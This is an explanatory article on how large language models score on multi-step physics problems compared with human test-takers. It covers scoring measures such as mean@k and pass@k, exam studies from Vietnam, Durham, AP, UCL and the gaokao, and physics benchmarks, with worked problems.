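# Large language models on multi-step physics problems, and how their scores compare with human test-takers

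## What a multi-step physics problem asks for, and how answers are scored

Large language models are computer programs that write text in reply to text. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and since then teachers, physicists and AI researchers have tested such programs on physics questions, at first from school and university exams, later from olympiads and current research. Many of them have compared the results with the marks of human test-takers. The early chatbots could answer one question on an exam perfectly and fail another, and much of the difference depended on how many linked steps the answer needed.

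### Recall and application

A recall question is one that a person answers by stating a fact, definition or formula, with no chain of inference. In a typical example from the Vietnamese national high school graduation exam, an alternating voltage of effective value U is applied across a pure inductor, a coil without resistance, whose opposition to the current is Z_L. Test-takers choose the formula for the current from four options, and the correct answer is I = U/Z_L. Dao, Le and colleagues (2023) gave this question to ChatGPT and Microsoft's BingChat in *Evaluation of ChatGPT and Microsoft Bing AI Chat Performances on Physics Exams*, and both chose correctly.

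The exam has four levels of difficulty: knowledge, comprehension, application and high application. In *VNHSGE*, their paper on the wider collection of exam questions, Dao, Le and colleagues (2023) trace these levels to Bloom's taxonomy, a ranking of learning aims that starts with remembering. The inductor question is at the knowledge level. A comprehension question about when two oscillations of equal frequency are in phase requires a small inference, unless the student has already met the rule. Whether a question tests only recall therefore depends partly on what the solver has already seen, which matters a good deal for language models because they have processed much of the public internet.

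A multi-step application problem requires the solver to picture the situation, choose the physical principles that govern it, turn those principles into equations, solve them, and check the result against the stated conditions and the units. Teachers and researchers divide this sequence slightly differently. *Instructional Strategies that Foster Effective Problem-Solving* (2023) gives students four steps: describe the problem in physics terms, plan, execute, and check that the answer makes sense. The University of Minnesota's *Problem-Solving Rubric* (2012), a scheme for marking written solutions, separates choosing a principle from applying it to specific conditions, since a student can name the right law and still write the wrong equation. According to Tschisgale, Maus and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating GPT- and Reasoning-based Large Language Models on Physics Olympiad Problems*, education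 researchers generally regard picturing the situation and choosing a strategy as the most important stages, and the mathematics that follows as more routine. In practice, solvers also move back and forth between stages.

### A worked exam problem

Light that passes through two narrow slits forms a row of bright and dark bands, or fringes, on a screen behind them. The Vietnamese exam has an application-level problem about this pattern. The slits are 0.5 mm apart, and the light has a single unknown wavelength between 380 and 640 nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre). Points M and N on the screen lie 6.4 mm and 9.6 mm from the central bright fringe. Both points are bright when the screen is 0.8 m from the slits, and exactly one of them is dark when it is 1.6 m away. Test-takers must find how many times N becomes bright as the screen moves slowly from the first position to the second, not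 counting the start.

The picture comes first. As the screen moves away the pattern spreads, so fringes sweep outward past the fixed point N, and the task is to count them. The principle is interference: a point is bright when light from one slit travels a whole number of wavelengths farther than light from the other, and dark when the difference is a whole number and a half. For small angles this gives the fringe formula

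x = pλD/a

where x is the distance from the centre, λ the wavelength, D the distance to the screen, a the gap between the slits, and p the order of the fringe, which counts outward from zero at the centre. A well-prepared student knows this formula by heart. It is the one step in the problem that recall can supply.

With the screen at 0.8 m, the equation for N gives λ = 6000/p nm, and the equation for M, which has its own order q, gives λ = 4000/q nm. The wavelength is the same at both points, so p/q must equal 3/2, and because both orders are whole numbers, p must be a multiple of 3. The allowed range of wavelengths limits p to values from 10 to 15, which leaves p = 12 (500 nm) and p = 15 (400 nm).

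To decide between them the solver has to go back to the condition about the dark point. Doubling the distance to the screen halves the order at each point:

| Wavelength | Order at N, 0.8 m → 1.6 m | Order at M, 0.8 m → 1.6 m | Dark point at 1.6 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 nm | 12 → 6 | 8 → 4 | none |
| 400 nm | 15 → 7.5 | 10 → 5 | N |

Only a wavelength of 400 nm fits. The order at N falls from 15 to 7.5, passing through every whole number from 14 to 8, so N turns bright seven times. Later steps depend on earlier ones, so a solver who overlooked the dark point and settled on 500 nm would get six even if they counted carefully.

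ChatGPT (the version of 13 February 2023) answered 4 and BingChat (15 April 2023) answered 3. Both began with a correct formula. ChatGPT then entered 6.4 mm as 6.4 × 10⁻⁹ m and obtained a wavelength of 4 × 10⁻¹² m, about a hundred thousand times too short for the range in the question. It went on to calculate 749 fringes, then chose the option "4" without explanation. BingChat never worked out the wavelength. Checking the units or the stated range would have exposed ChatGPT's mistake, but later chatbots skipped such checks too. In a test by Fabian Kieser and Peter Wulff, described by Tschisgale and colleagues, ChatGPT-4 followed the usual stages on a mechanics problem but consistently left out the final evaluation.

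A problem is well-posed when its statement determines one correct answer. The Vietnamese original of the slit problem, which the chatbots received, is well-posed, but the English translation that Dao and colleagues print beside it omits the condition that M and N are both bright at 0.8 m. Without that condition, five wavelengths fit, and the count at N is five, six or seven depending on the wavelength.

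### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a large network of simple calculating units. Developers train it on enormous amounts of text, adjusting the strengths of the connections between units to improve its predictions of text. The model answers a question one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, based on the question and its reply so far, then draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws a token other than the most likely one. Because the draw is random, the same model can answer a question correctly once and incorrectly the next time.

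This procedure suits the inductor question well, because the formula I = U/Z_L appears in many textbooks and a model trained on such text will give it a high probability. No sentence in the training text leads straight from the slit problem to "seven", unless that text included the exam problem and its solution. Researchers call this contamination, and it lets a model answer a multi-step problem by something close to recall.

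Writing out the working helps a model because each line becomes part of the input for the next. Once "λ = 400 nm" is on the page, only a short step remains. A model that has to give the count immediately has no intermediate result to build on. Users of early chatbots found that telling a model to work "step by step", a technique known as chain-of-thought prompting, could raise accuracy on many kinds of task. But a wrong line also becomes input for everything after it, and models of the GPT-4 generation wrote from start to finish without planning or revising.

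Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024, write out their working at length before they answer. Their developers train them to do this by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. For mathematics and code, the reward can depend on whether the result is right, because that is easy to verify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates the effect with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and stays dry until it is drowned. A model that did not write out its working answered "a sugar cube". A reasoning model listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared each with the clues, and settled on coffee beans. The extra text takes more computing power for every answer, and it can still be rambling or repetitive. Tschisgale and colleagues add that the term "reasoning"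 is borrowed from humans, and that the process it describes in these models is quite unlike human thought.

An agent is a language model together with software, often called a harness, that gives it tools such as web search or the ability to write and run programs. An agent can numerically solve an equation that cannot be solved on paper, then continue from the result. Even with tools, later steps still depend on earlier ones. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built on GLM 5.3 that made a sign error early in a set of linked problems and carried it through the set. An agent's score is also not directly comparable with that of a model working alone, because the tools contribute to the result.

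### Marking a single answer

Every test needs a reference solution (the answer treated as correct) and a grader (the person, program or model that decides whether a given answer matches it). The simplest scheme is to check only the final answer. This takes little effort and is usually objective, but it can give credit for faulty reasoning or for a blind guess, which would be right a quarter of the time with four options. In 2023, ChatGPT chose the right option on a high-application question about an alternating-current circuit, although the last line of its working did not follow from the lines before it.

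Step-level marking gives credit for correct intermediate steps as well as for the final answer. On the slit problem, this scheme might award one point each for the fringe formula, the two candidate wavelengths, the choice of 400 nm and the count. BingChat would have earned some credit for its formula, which received none on the exam.

Step-level marking requires human judgement. Tschisgale and colleagues marked 600 model-written solutions using the official marking schemes of the German Physics Olympiad, and a second marker independently scored 60 of them. Before discussing their disagreements, the two markers differed by an average of 4.5% to 15.2% of the available points, depending on the problem. A small gap between the scores of a model and a group of students can therefore be within the normal disagreement between markers.

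### Scoring repeated attempts

Since a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, researchers often pose each question several times. Two common measures are mean@k, the average accuracy over k independent attempts at each question, and pass@k, the share of questions that the model solves in at least one of k attempts. The two can differ widely for the same set of answers.

Suppose a model tries four questions four times each and gets 4, 3, 1 and 0 attempts right. Eight of its sixteen answers are correct, so mean@4 is 50%. It solved three of the four questions at least once, so pass@4 is 75%.

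Real scores show the same gap. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) report a mean@4 of 87.24% and a pass@4 of 97.96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on 49 problems in condensed matter theory, the physics of solids and liquids, after experts had corrected the problem set. The model solved 48 of the 49 problems at least once, but 25 of its 196 answers were wrong. Mean@4 is the more useful figure for someone who asks once and relies on the reply, and Ansari and colleagues also treat it as the better guide to reliability.

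Pass@k comes from research on computer code, where a programmer can run several candidate programs and keep one that works. As *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) explains, the usual method collects n attempts, counts the c correct ones, and estimates the chance that a random selection of k attempts contains at least one success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and the benchmark score is the average over all questions. For example, ChatGPT-4 solved Kieser and Wulff's mechanics problem in 5 of 10 attempts, which gives an estimated pass@4 of 1 − 5/210, or about 98%. The estimate assumes that the attempts are independent. A high pass@k helps a physics student only if the student can tell which of the k answers is right.

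A student normally sits an exam once, so mean@k is closer to an exam mark. Some tests of models also use a single run because of the expense. Chandra and colleagues did this, and warn that their accuracy figures therefore contain random error.

### Placing a score among people

A score distribution shows how many human test-takers got each possible mark. In 2022, 325,525 candidates took the Vietnamese physics exam. The average mark was 6.72 out of 10, and the most common was 7.25. A mark's percentile is the share of a stated group, the reference population, who scored below it. Calculated from the published counts, a mark of 7.25 was at the 56th percentile that year. A mark of 6.75 was slightly above average but higher than the marks of only 43% of candidates, because a long tail of low marks pulled the average down.

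### From 2023 to late 2026

In early 2023 neither ChatGPT nor BingChat could count the fringes at N, one of 40 questions in a 50-minute exam. In October 2026 Chandra and colleagues reported that GPT-6-Astra, running as an agent in OpenAI's Codex software, had reached the correct final answer on 49 of 50 unpublished research calculations. A typical calculation would take a world expert up to about a day. Results vary more on other new tests. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on deriving published results in theoretical physics, with a marking scheme for each sub-question. The models got between 49% and 68% of whole problems right.

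## Student exams: models' marks beside published student scores

### The Vietnamese graduation exam in 2023

The slit problem was one of 200 multiple-choice questions that Dao and colleagues gave to ChatGPT and BingChat in Vietnamese. Vietnam's education ministry had released the questions in five sample papers, one for each year from 2019 to 2023. Each paper has 40 questions, each worth a quarter of a mark and graded against an answer key.

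The questions get harder through the paper. Roughly the first 20 are at the knowledge level and carry half the marks, the next 10 are at the comprehension level and carry a quarter, and the last 10 are at the application and high application levels and carry the remaining quarter. A candidate who answered the first 30 questions correctly and left the rest blank would get 7.5 out of 10, well above the student average in every year from 2019 to 2022.

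Dao and colleagues published accuracy by question position in the exam paper rather than by level. Over the five exam papers, ChatGPT was right more than half the time at positions 1 to 32 and less than half the time at positions 33 to 40. BingChat's accuracy dropped at about the same place. From question 32 onwards, the two chatbots rarely both answered correctly. Each position's figure is very rough because it covers only five questions, but ChatGPT's scores stayed low for eight positions in a row. Dao and colleagues concluded that neither chatbot could handle the high application level.

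But the hard questions do not account for all the lost marks. ChatGPT missed 78 of the 200 questions and BingChat missed 68. Only 50 questions were in the last ten places, so ChatGPT must have missed at least 28 easier ones and BingChat at least 18. Also, one chatbot was right and the other wrong on 60 of the 200 questions, which would not happen if difficulty alone decided the result.

Dao and colleagues then set the marks beside those of students:

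| Year | ChatGPT | BingChat | Student average | Most common student mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 6.00 | 5.50 | 5.57 | 6.25 |
| 2020 | 6.25 | 6.75 | 6.72 | 7.75 |
| 2021 | 6.00 | 6.75 | 6.56 | 7.50 |
| 2022 | 6.50 | 6.75 | 6.72 | 7.25 |
| 2023 | 5.75 | 7.25 | not given | not given |

They concluded that both chatbots performed worse than Vietnamese students, which is true of the students' most common mark but not of their average. Neither chatbot reached the most common mark in any year. ChatGPT beat the average student in 2019, and BingChat did so in each of the next three years, twice by only 0.03 of a mark. Over the four years with student data, both chatbots averaged close to the students' 6.39, with ChatGPT at 6.19 and BingChat at 6.44.

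Even this comparison is loose, because the models answered sample papers and the students sat the official exam. The ministry publishes the samples to show teachers and students what the official exam will look like, according to Dao and colleagues' paper on the wider question collection. A slight difference in difficulty between the two could account for a gap of a few hundredths of a mark.

The sample papers were on free public websites, so either chatbot might have seen them in training, and BingChat was also part of a search engine. This may have raised the chatbots' scores. However, BingChat gave no answer to questions that depended on a picture, which candidates in the exam hall could see, and this may have lowered its score.

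ChatGPT had similar trouble with mathematics. According to *Investigating the Effectiveness of ChatGPT in Mathematical Reasoning and Problem Solving* (2023), it answered 147 of 250 questions correctly on maths papers for the same exam, and few of its correct answers were at the two upper levels.

### University courses and OpenAI's own test

The physicist Gerd Kortemeyer tested ChatGPT on a first-year, calculus-based physics course as if it were a student. According to *Summary of ChatGPT-Related Research* (2023), the course consisted of online homework, programming exercises, exams and clicker questions (short questions students answer electronically during a lecture). The topics ranged from classical mechanics to modern physics.

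Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023) report in *GPTEval* that ChatGPT earned 53.05% after weighting, enough for course credit but below the average a student needs to graduate. It scored over 90% on the clicker questions and the programming but did poorly on homework and exams, partly because of mathematical errors. The total therefore depends a good deal on the weights, and the same answers would have passed comfortably if clicker questions had counted for more. The comparison is with thresholds that a teacher sets, not with students' marks.

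Consistent with the clicker result, West (2023) found in *AI and the FCI* that the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT by some measures matched or beat the median student after one semester of physics. The test was a modified version of the Force Concept Inventory, which covers basic ideas about motion and force.

Some early evaluations came from the companies that built the models. *Testing LLM performance on the Physics GRE* (2023) mentions OpenAI's test of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on AP Physics 2. The College Board runs the Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which test American high-school students on introductory university material, and grades them from 1 to 5. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 earned a 4, between the 66th and 84th percentiles of test-takers, and that GPT-3.5 earned a 3, between the 30th and 66th. The percentiles are ranges because many students share each grade. Dao and colleagues reprint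 the GPT-3.5 range as an accuracy of 30% to 66% and plot it beside their own percentages of correct answers, but GPT-3.5's share of correct answers could have been quite different from its percentile.

### Durham University's exams

Yeadon and Halliday (2023) ran a larger test in *Exploring Durham University Physics Exams with Large Language Models*. They used 593 questions, worth 2,504 marks, from 42 exam papers that Durham set between 2018 and 2022. The papers covered ten courses, from the first year of a bachelor's degree to the final year of a master's. Only people with a Durham account could open the papers, so the models were unlikely to have memorised the questions.

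The academics who had marked the students' exams also marked the models' answers. They knew these answers came from models, since Yeadon and Halliday asked them to note every question on which a model lacked necessary information.

GPT-4 averaged 49.4%, above the 40% pass mark, and GPT-3.5 averaged 38.6%, just below it. GPT-4 scored considerably below the average student in most courses but came close in Theoretical Astrophysics and in Foundations of Physics 3A, a third-year core course. The two models' averages do not cover exactly the same questions, because the markers assessed only GPT-4 on three of the ten courses. The student averages are for whole modules from 2018 to 2021, while the exam papers run to 2022.

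The set-up put the models at a disadvantage. Yeadon and Halliday sent each part of a question separately, because including earlier parts and answers would have exceeded the message length limit. The models therefore didn't see part (a) when a later part began "using your answer to part (a)". They also received no graphics, and their instructions forbade sketches. Of the words Yeadon and Halliday checked, "sketch" had the strongest association with low marks. GPT-4 scored zero on 30% of its answers and averaged 65.6% on the others. Some of those zeros must come from missing information, but the published averages do not separate them from zeros caused by mistakes in physics.

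Splitting the questions also changes what the marks measure. A student may carry an error from part (a) into part (b). A model given each part separately cannot do this, but it also lacks any correct results from earlier parts, which can cause other errors. The Durham averages are therefore a poor guide to how GPT-4 would have done on a long problem from beginning to end.

The exam papers contain some evidence on recall. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Durham moved to open-book exams and adapted its questions to rely less on memorised facts. GPT-3.5's average fell from 41.6% on the earlier papers to 33.6% on the later ones, while GPT-4's fell less, from 50.8% to 47.5%. GPT-4 tended to score higher on questions containing "explain" and lower on those containing "calculate", though these correlations were weak. Neither the length of a question nor the year of study made a clear difference.

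### AP free-response questions, 2015 to 2025

By late 2025, free chatbots were scoring 80% or 90% on written physics questions. Paul, Kaur and colleagues' *How Well Do AI Systems Solve AP Physics?* (2026) tested four of them on the free-response sections of AP Physics 1 and 2, where students write out their solutions. Physics 1 is mainly mechanics, and Physics 2 includes electricity, heat, optics and modern physics. The questions came from every year between 2015 and 2025 except 2020, when the pandemic disrupted the exam. The table gives each model's average over the ten years, with its lowest and highest yearly scores in brackets.

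| Model | AP Physics 1 (%) | AP Physics 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 4.1 mini | 86.6 (73.0–97.8) | 82.5 (70.0–97.7) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.9 (72.6–100) | 91.2 (83.2–99.3) |
| Claude 4.0 Sonnet | 91.7 (71.9–100) | 84.1 (73.1–92.9) |
| DeepSeek R1 | 89.7 (72.0–100) | 92.0 (84.1–97.8) |

Three physicists from different American institutions independently marked every response, using the College Board's guidelines for step-level marking. They agreed closely on Physics 1 and less closely on Physics 2, especially on DeepSeek's answers. Paul and colleagues do not report hiding the models' names from the physicists.

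The models received the diagrams but were instructed to describe in words any graph a student would have to draw, and the physicists marked the descriptions. The test also left out the multiple-choice half of the exam.

All the questions and marking guidelines were public before the test, so the models could have seen both in training. All four models scored at least 97.8% on the 2021 Physics 1 paper but below 80% on those from 2017 and 2022. If they had simply memorised the solutions, their marks should have been high every year, though memory may still have helped with particular questions. Testing on a single paper can also be misleading, since Claude's mark on Physics 1 ranged from 72% to 100% depending on the year.

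Many of the lost marks came from misread pictures. In a Physics 1 question from 2017, two blocks slide down frictionless ramps of the same height but different shapes, then fall off a table. Several responses had the blocks landing at the same time because both leave the table at the same height. This leaves out the time each block spends on its ramp, which depends on the ramp's shape. In a question about a wave on a string, all four models gave the wrong direction for the acceleration of a point at the bottom of a trough. The acceleration is upwards, towards the string's resting position.

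An early error could make the rest of an answer wrong. A Physics 2 question from 2021 included a graph of pressure against volume for samples of gas. All four models misread values from the graph, failed to identify the temperatures, and then got the direction of heat flow between two samples wrong. Paul and colleagues found that the models were most reliable when a problem could be reduced to algebra with clearly defined equations.

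The paper describes the models' averages above 82% as comparable to strong human performance but reports no student marks alongside them. Grading by College Board guidelines makes the models' marks resemble a student's, but a comparison would still require students' results on the same questions.

### Undergraduate problems at University College London

Newer models came close to full marks on university problems. In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) used 30 questions from earlier research at University College London, ten each on classical mechanics, electromagnetism and quantum mechanics. For each topic, two questions asked for explanations and eight asked for calculations, to match a normal undergraduate exam. They tested one group of models between November 2024 and February 2025, and another in November and December 2025 on 18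 of the 30 questions. Each model answered every question three times, and the scores below are averages of the three attempts (mean@3).

| Model | Questions | Mechanics (%) | Quantum mechanics (%) | Electromagnetism (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 30 | 85.2 | 85.1 | 55.7 |
| o3-mini-high | 30 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 90.5 |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | 18 | 98.7 | 100 | 98.0 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 18 | 99.4 | 98.3 | 96.6 |
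| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18 | 100 | 97.7 | 96.6 |

People marked the answers against a written scheme. A correct final number earned no marks if the model had forced it from faulty steps, so these scores give no credit for lucky answers like ChatGPT's to the Vietnamese circuit question. Donaldson and colleagues checked the 2025 answers twice, but do not describe the marking as blind.

Electromagnetism was the weakest subject for most of these models, and a few questions accounted for most of the lost marks. One required reading a circuit diagram, and the earliest models scored between 12% and 15% on it. Another, worth 11 marks, ended with finding the direction of an induced current. Almost every model in the first group scored exactly 10 on it, because it did the calculation correctly but chose the wrong direction. On a third question, models often lost marks for not stating that light is an electromagnetic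 wave, which the marking scheme required.

Because so much depended on pictures, Donaldson and colleagues wrote 15 new questions that no one could solve without the diagram. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 100% in mechanics and electromagnetism and 96.3% in quantum mechanics. ChatGPT-5.1 scored between 93% and 96% in each subject. The models could not have memorised solutions to these new questions, although similar diagrams appear in many textbooks.

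The questions and conditions differed too much between these results and GPT-4's 49.4% at Durham to conclude that models doubled their marks in two and a half years. At University College London the models received whole questions, and ChatGPT-4o was already scoring 85% in two of the three subjects in late 2024. Comparisons on the same set of questions are more reliable, and they show that o3-mini-high scored clearly higher than ChatGPT-4o, with the largest gain in electromagnetism.

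No students answered these questions for the study, so there is no student average to compare with the models' scores. Several models scored at or near 100%, so the questions also cannot be used to rank those models.

### National exams in 2026

A newer study of the Vietnamese graduation exam avoids the main fault of the 2023 comparison. In *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the official 2025 and 2026 papers and compared their marks with those of candidates who sat the same papers. The models answered 632 questions from 11 subjects, including physics, and received the figures with the questions. All marks were based on the ministry's answer keys and marking rules.

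Vietnam reformed the exam in 2025. The physics paper now has 18 multiple-choice questions worth 4.5 marks in total, six short-answer questions worth 1.5 in total, and four true-or-false questions worth one mark each. Each true-or-false question contains four statements. A candidate who judges all four correctly gets the full mark, but three correct statements earn half a mark, two earn a quarter, and one earns a tenth. A single mistake therefore loses more marks than it would if each statement had equal value.

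Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 averaged 9.67 out of 10 on 18 complete exam papers in various subjects, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 9.64. Each got full marks on eight papers. On the other ten, Claude lost an average of about 0.6 marks per paper. These averages include subjects such as history and English, so they are not marks for physics alone. They are still well above the physics results from 2023, when neither of the two chatbots tested scored above 7.25 on any of the sample papers.

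Nguyen and colleagues also looked for signs of contamination. The 2026 exam papers came out on 19 June 2026, while the 2025 papers had been public for over a year. A model that had memorised the older papers should score lower on the newer ones, after adjusting for changes in difficulty. They found no statistically significant drop across ten subjects, but they treat this as inconclusive because they could have missed a small effect.

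The marking rules alone can change how a model compares with students. An open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, judged 92.6% of the true-or-false statements correctly but earned 88.4% of the available marks for them. On the 2025 history exam, it placed at the 77th percentile of candidates under the official rule, but would have placed at the 90th if each statement had earned equal credit. A model's percentage of correct answers is therefore not enough to place it among students. Dao and colleagues could convert percentages directly into marks in 2023 only because every question on the old physics exam was worth the same number of marks.

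In China, the university entrance exam (the gaokao) now prompts similar tests every summer. After the June 2026 exam, the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 (*Yangcheng Evening News*) reported on eight models that had taken papers in every subject (*广东高考放榜，大模型“高考全科”测评*, 2026). The science total combined physics with chemistry, biology, Chinese, mathematics and English. Claude Opus 4.8 and iFlytek's Spark X2 shared first place with 708 marks out of 750, which would have put them among the top candidates in Guangdong, whose results the province keeps hidden.

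Two experienced teachers independently marked the essays and written solutions without knowing which model had produced them. This was the only one of these exam tests explicitly reported to have used blind marking. The testers pieced the questions together from versions circulating online and acknowledged that these might differ from the originals. They used the models' web versions, and the newspaper does not mention whether web search was off, so a model might have found discussions of the questions.

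The total is 42 marks below the maximum across six subjects, with no separate figure for physics. According to the newspaper, the models differed more in mathematics and physics than in languages, especially on the final problems and others that needed several steps of derivation. A smaller test by the technology outlet 智东西, reported in *从高考数学满分到AI辅助填志愿，国产大模型走到哪一步了？* (2026), gave Tencent's Yuanbao assistant 150 out of 150 for mathematics but did not include physics.

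### Papers that students find hard

A mark on a student exam helps predict how a model will do on similar papers under similar conditions. It is less useful for predicting which questions the model will fail. A high-scoring model may fail questions that weaker students find easy, although people often assume that a high-scoring student can answer them.

Nguyen and colleagues ranked their 18 exam papers by the candidates' average mark and again by each model's mark. Correlations between the candidates' ranking and the models' rankings were weak, from −0.14 to 0.35, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation, and none was statistically significant. Candidates had their lowest average, 4.78, on the 2025 mathematics paper, on which Qwen3.5-27B scored 10 out of 10. That model's lowest standing relative to candidates was on the 2025 history paper, where they averaged 6.52. The models'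 rankings were much more similar to one another, with a correlation of 0.86 between those for Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.5.

These figures compare scores on whole exam papers, most of them in other subjects. In the 2023 physics exams, ChatGPT and BingChat got questions wrong more often towards the end, where the ministry had put those it considered hardest for students. To find out whether newer models and students struggle with the same steps in physics, researchers would need both groups' marks on each question, but the Vietnamese studies have only the students' totals and the Durham study has only course averages. None of these exams tested laboratory work, which is a large part of what physics students learn.

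## Benchmarks that sort physics problems by skill and difficulty

Student exams mix recall with application, and their results seldom show which kind of question a model lost marks on. In 2025 several research teams tried to measure this directly by building benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with reference solutions for comparing models. The teams labelled each problem by the skill it required or by its difficulty.

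### Skill labels in UGPhysics

Xin Xu, Qiyun Xu and colleagues (2025), in *UGPhysics*, collected 5,520 text-only problems from undergraduate exercise books in Chinese and translated them into English. Where one part of a problem depended on an earlier part, they turned it into a separate problem and supplied the missing information. OpenAI's GPT-4o then read each problem with its solution and chose the label that best described the thinking required:

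- Knowledge recall (584 problems): stating concepts, formulas, units or definitions, without deep reasoning or complex calculation.
- Laws application (1,957 problems): knowing what a physical law states and when it holds, and deciding whether it fits a given situation.
- Math derivation (2,220 problems): deriving a new relationship from known laws.
- Practical application (553 problems): analysing a real situation, building a physical model of it and calculating a result, such as the final velocity of a car.

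Another 206 problems fit none of these categories. Practical application is the closest match for a multi-step problem like the one about the slits, though a derivation can also take many steps.

The table gives the percentage of correct final answers in English for six of the 31 models, all released by early 2025.

| Model | Recall | Laws | Practical | Derivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 69.2 | 53.6 | 47.9 | 42.2 |
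| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 64.4 | 49.4 | 43.0 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4o | 63.4 | 42.5 | 34.5 | 31.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 61.3 | 41.4 | 33.8 | 33.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.8 | 30.8 | 24.6 | 20.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.9 | 16.0 | 14.1 | 8.0 |

All 31 models scored highest on recall in both languages. The gap between recall and practical application was 21 points for o1-mini and 29 points for GPT-4o. The reasoning model o1-mini led GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, by 6 points on recall and by 11 to 13 points on the other three skills. This would be expected if writing out the reasoning helps most when steps depend on each other, but the two models also differ in other ways, and o1-mini was allowed twice as much text per answer.

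Qwen2.5-Math-72B, which had extra training in mathematics, beat the general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B by 5 to 6 points on derivations in both languages, but by less than 2 points on practical application. Setting up a physical situation therefore seems to be a partly separate skill from doing the mathematics that follows.

### Solution steps in PhysReason

In *PhysReason*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) counted the steps in each reference solution. Their 1,200 problems come from university entrance exams and international competitions, and 81% include a diagram. A quarter are "knowledge" problems, whose solutions average 3.3 steps. The rest are "reasoning" problems, divided equally into easy (5.0 steps), medium (8.4) and hard (15.6).

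None of the strongest models in early 2025 (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini-high) averaged 60%. Accuracy fell from 75.11% on knowledge problems to 31.95% on hard ones. Even the knowledge problems usually take about three steps, so this comparison is mainly between short and long chains of inference. Some drop is likely even if every step is equally hard, because each extra step is another chance to make a mistake.

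The scoring rule adds to the effect. Zhang and colleagues weight each part of a problem by the number of steps in its reference solution. If a problem has three parts that take one, one and two steps, a model that gets only the last part wrong earns half the marks, although it answered two of the three parts correctly.

To find where a solution went wrong, Zhang and colleagues used a language model to match each reference step with the corresponding passage in the solution. A step earned half its credit for the formula and half for the value. The first step without full credit counted as the point of failure, and the language model assigned it one of seven error types. On 1,000 solutions that people had checked, this procedure located the first error 97% to 98% of the time. Models given the solution and asked to find the error did so 33% to 38% of the time.

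Four types of error stood out: misapplying a theorem, misunderstanding the physical process, miscalculating, and overlooking a condition. In one example, a car brakes for a 6-metre line of children crossing a 6-metre-wide road at 0.5 metres per second, and the task is to find how long the car must wait. The model correctly found that the car takes 4 seconds to stop. It then divided the width of the road by the walking speed and answered 12 seconds. Its formulas were correct, but it left out the length of the line. The last child starts 6 metres behind the first, so the line takes 24 seconds to clear the road, and the car stands still for 20 of them.

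### Olympiad problems and undergraduate problems

The hard problems in PhysReason also involve more theorems, so missing knowledge could explain part of the drop. In *Scaling Physical Reasoning with the PHYSICS Dataset*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) offer a way to separate knowledge from reasoning. They took 8,284 problems from more than 100 textbooks, translated each between Chinese and English, and set aside 2,000 of the resulting questions for testing. They sorted the problems into four difficulty levels, mostly by source textbook. The table shows accuracy in percent.

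| Model | High school | School Olympiad | Undergraduate, non-majors | Physics majors and postgraduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (high) | 87.5 | 71.8 | 73.1 | 52.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.3 | 59.7 | 67.5 | 49.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.1 | 43.4 | 63.2 | 38.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking | 68.8 | 53.6 | 58.9 | 44.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 87.5 | 60.6 | 56.0 | 41.0 |

Most models did worse on school Olympiad problems than on undergraduate physics problems for non-physics majors, even though the undergraduate problems require broader knowledge. The Olympiad problems use less physics but in more demanding ways. If missing knowledge had been the main obstacle, the models should have found the Olympiad problems easier. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the models had the basic knowledge but lacked the reasoning ability.

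This conclusion fits some models better than others. Gemini 2.5 Pro's gap was 20 points, o3's was 1, and GPT-4.1 did better on the Olympiad problems. Most of the published percentages are consistent with a group of 196 Olympiad questions, or 98 problems in two languages. With so few problems, o3's gap could easily be due to chance, but Gemini's is too large for that.

In their error analysis, experts classified 100 wrong answers from Grok 3 (Think) and put nearly 60% under "knowledge deficit". This category includes modelling errors, such as ignoring friction or leaving out a constraint, so the result does not necessarily contradict the conclusion. The model that left out the length of the line of children would belong here, although its error did not come from a missing physics fact. Under the UGPhysics definitions, building a physical model is part of practical application.

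### Scores from human experts

A model's low score may only mean that the problems are very hard, so two teams also tested people on their problems. For *PHYBench*, Qiu, Guo and colleagues (2025) recruited 178 physics students at Peking University to write, adapt and refine problems from high-school to Olympiad level. The final benchmark has 500 text-only problems. Each asks for a single formula and should require no outside information.

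In one problem, three balls of mass m hang in a vertical line from the ceiling, connected by strings of length l. A hammer gives the top ball a horizontal velocity v₀. The task is to find the tension in the middle string at that instant. The top ball starts to swing in a circle about the ceiling, so it accelerates upwards at v₀²/l. Relative to the top ball, the middle ball also moves in a circle, which adds another v₀²/l. The two lower balls therefore accelerate upwards at 2v₀²/l, and the middle string must support their weight and provide this acceleration:

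T = 2mg + 4mv₀²/l

A solver who treats the top ball as a fixed support gets 2mv₀²/l for the second term. The problem uses only Newton's second law and the formula for circular motion, both of which students learn at school.

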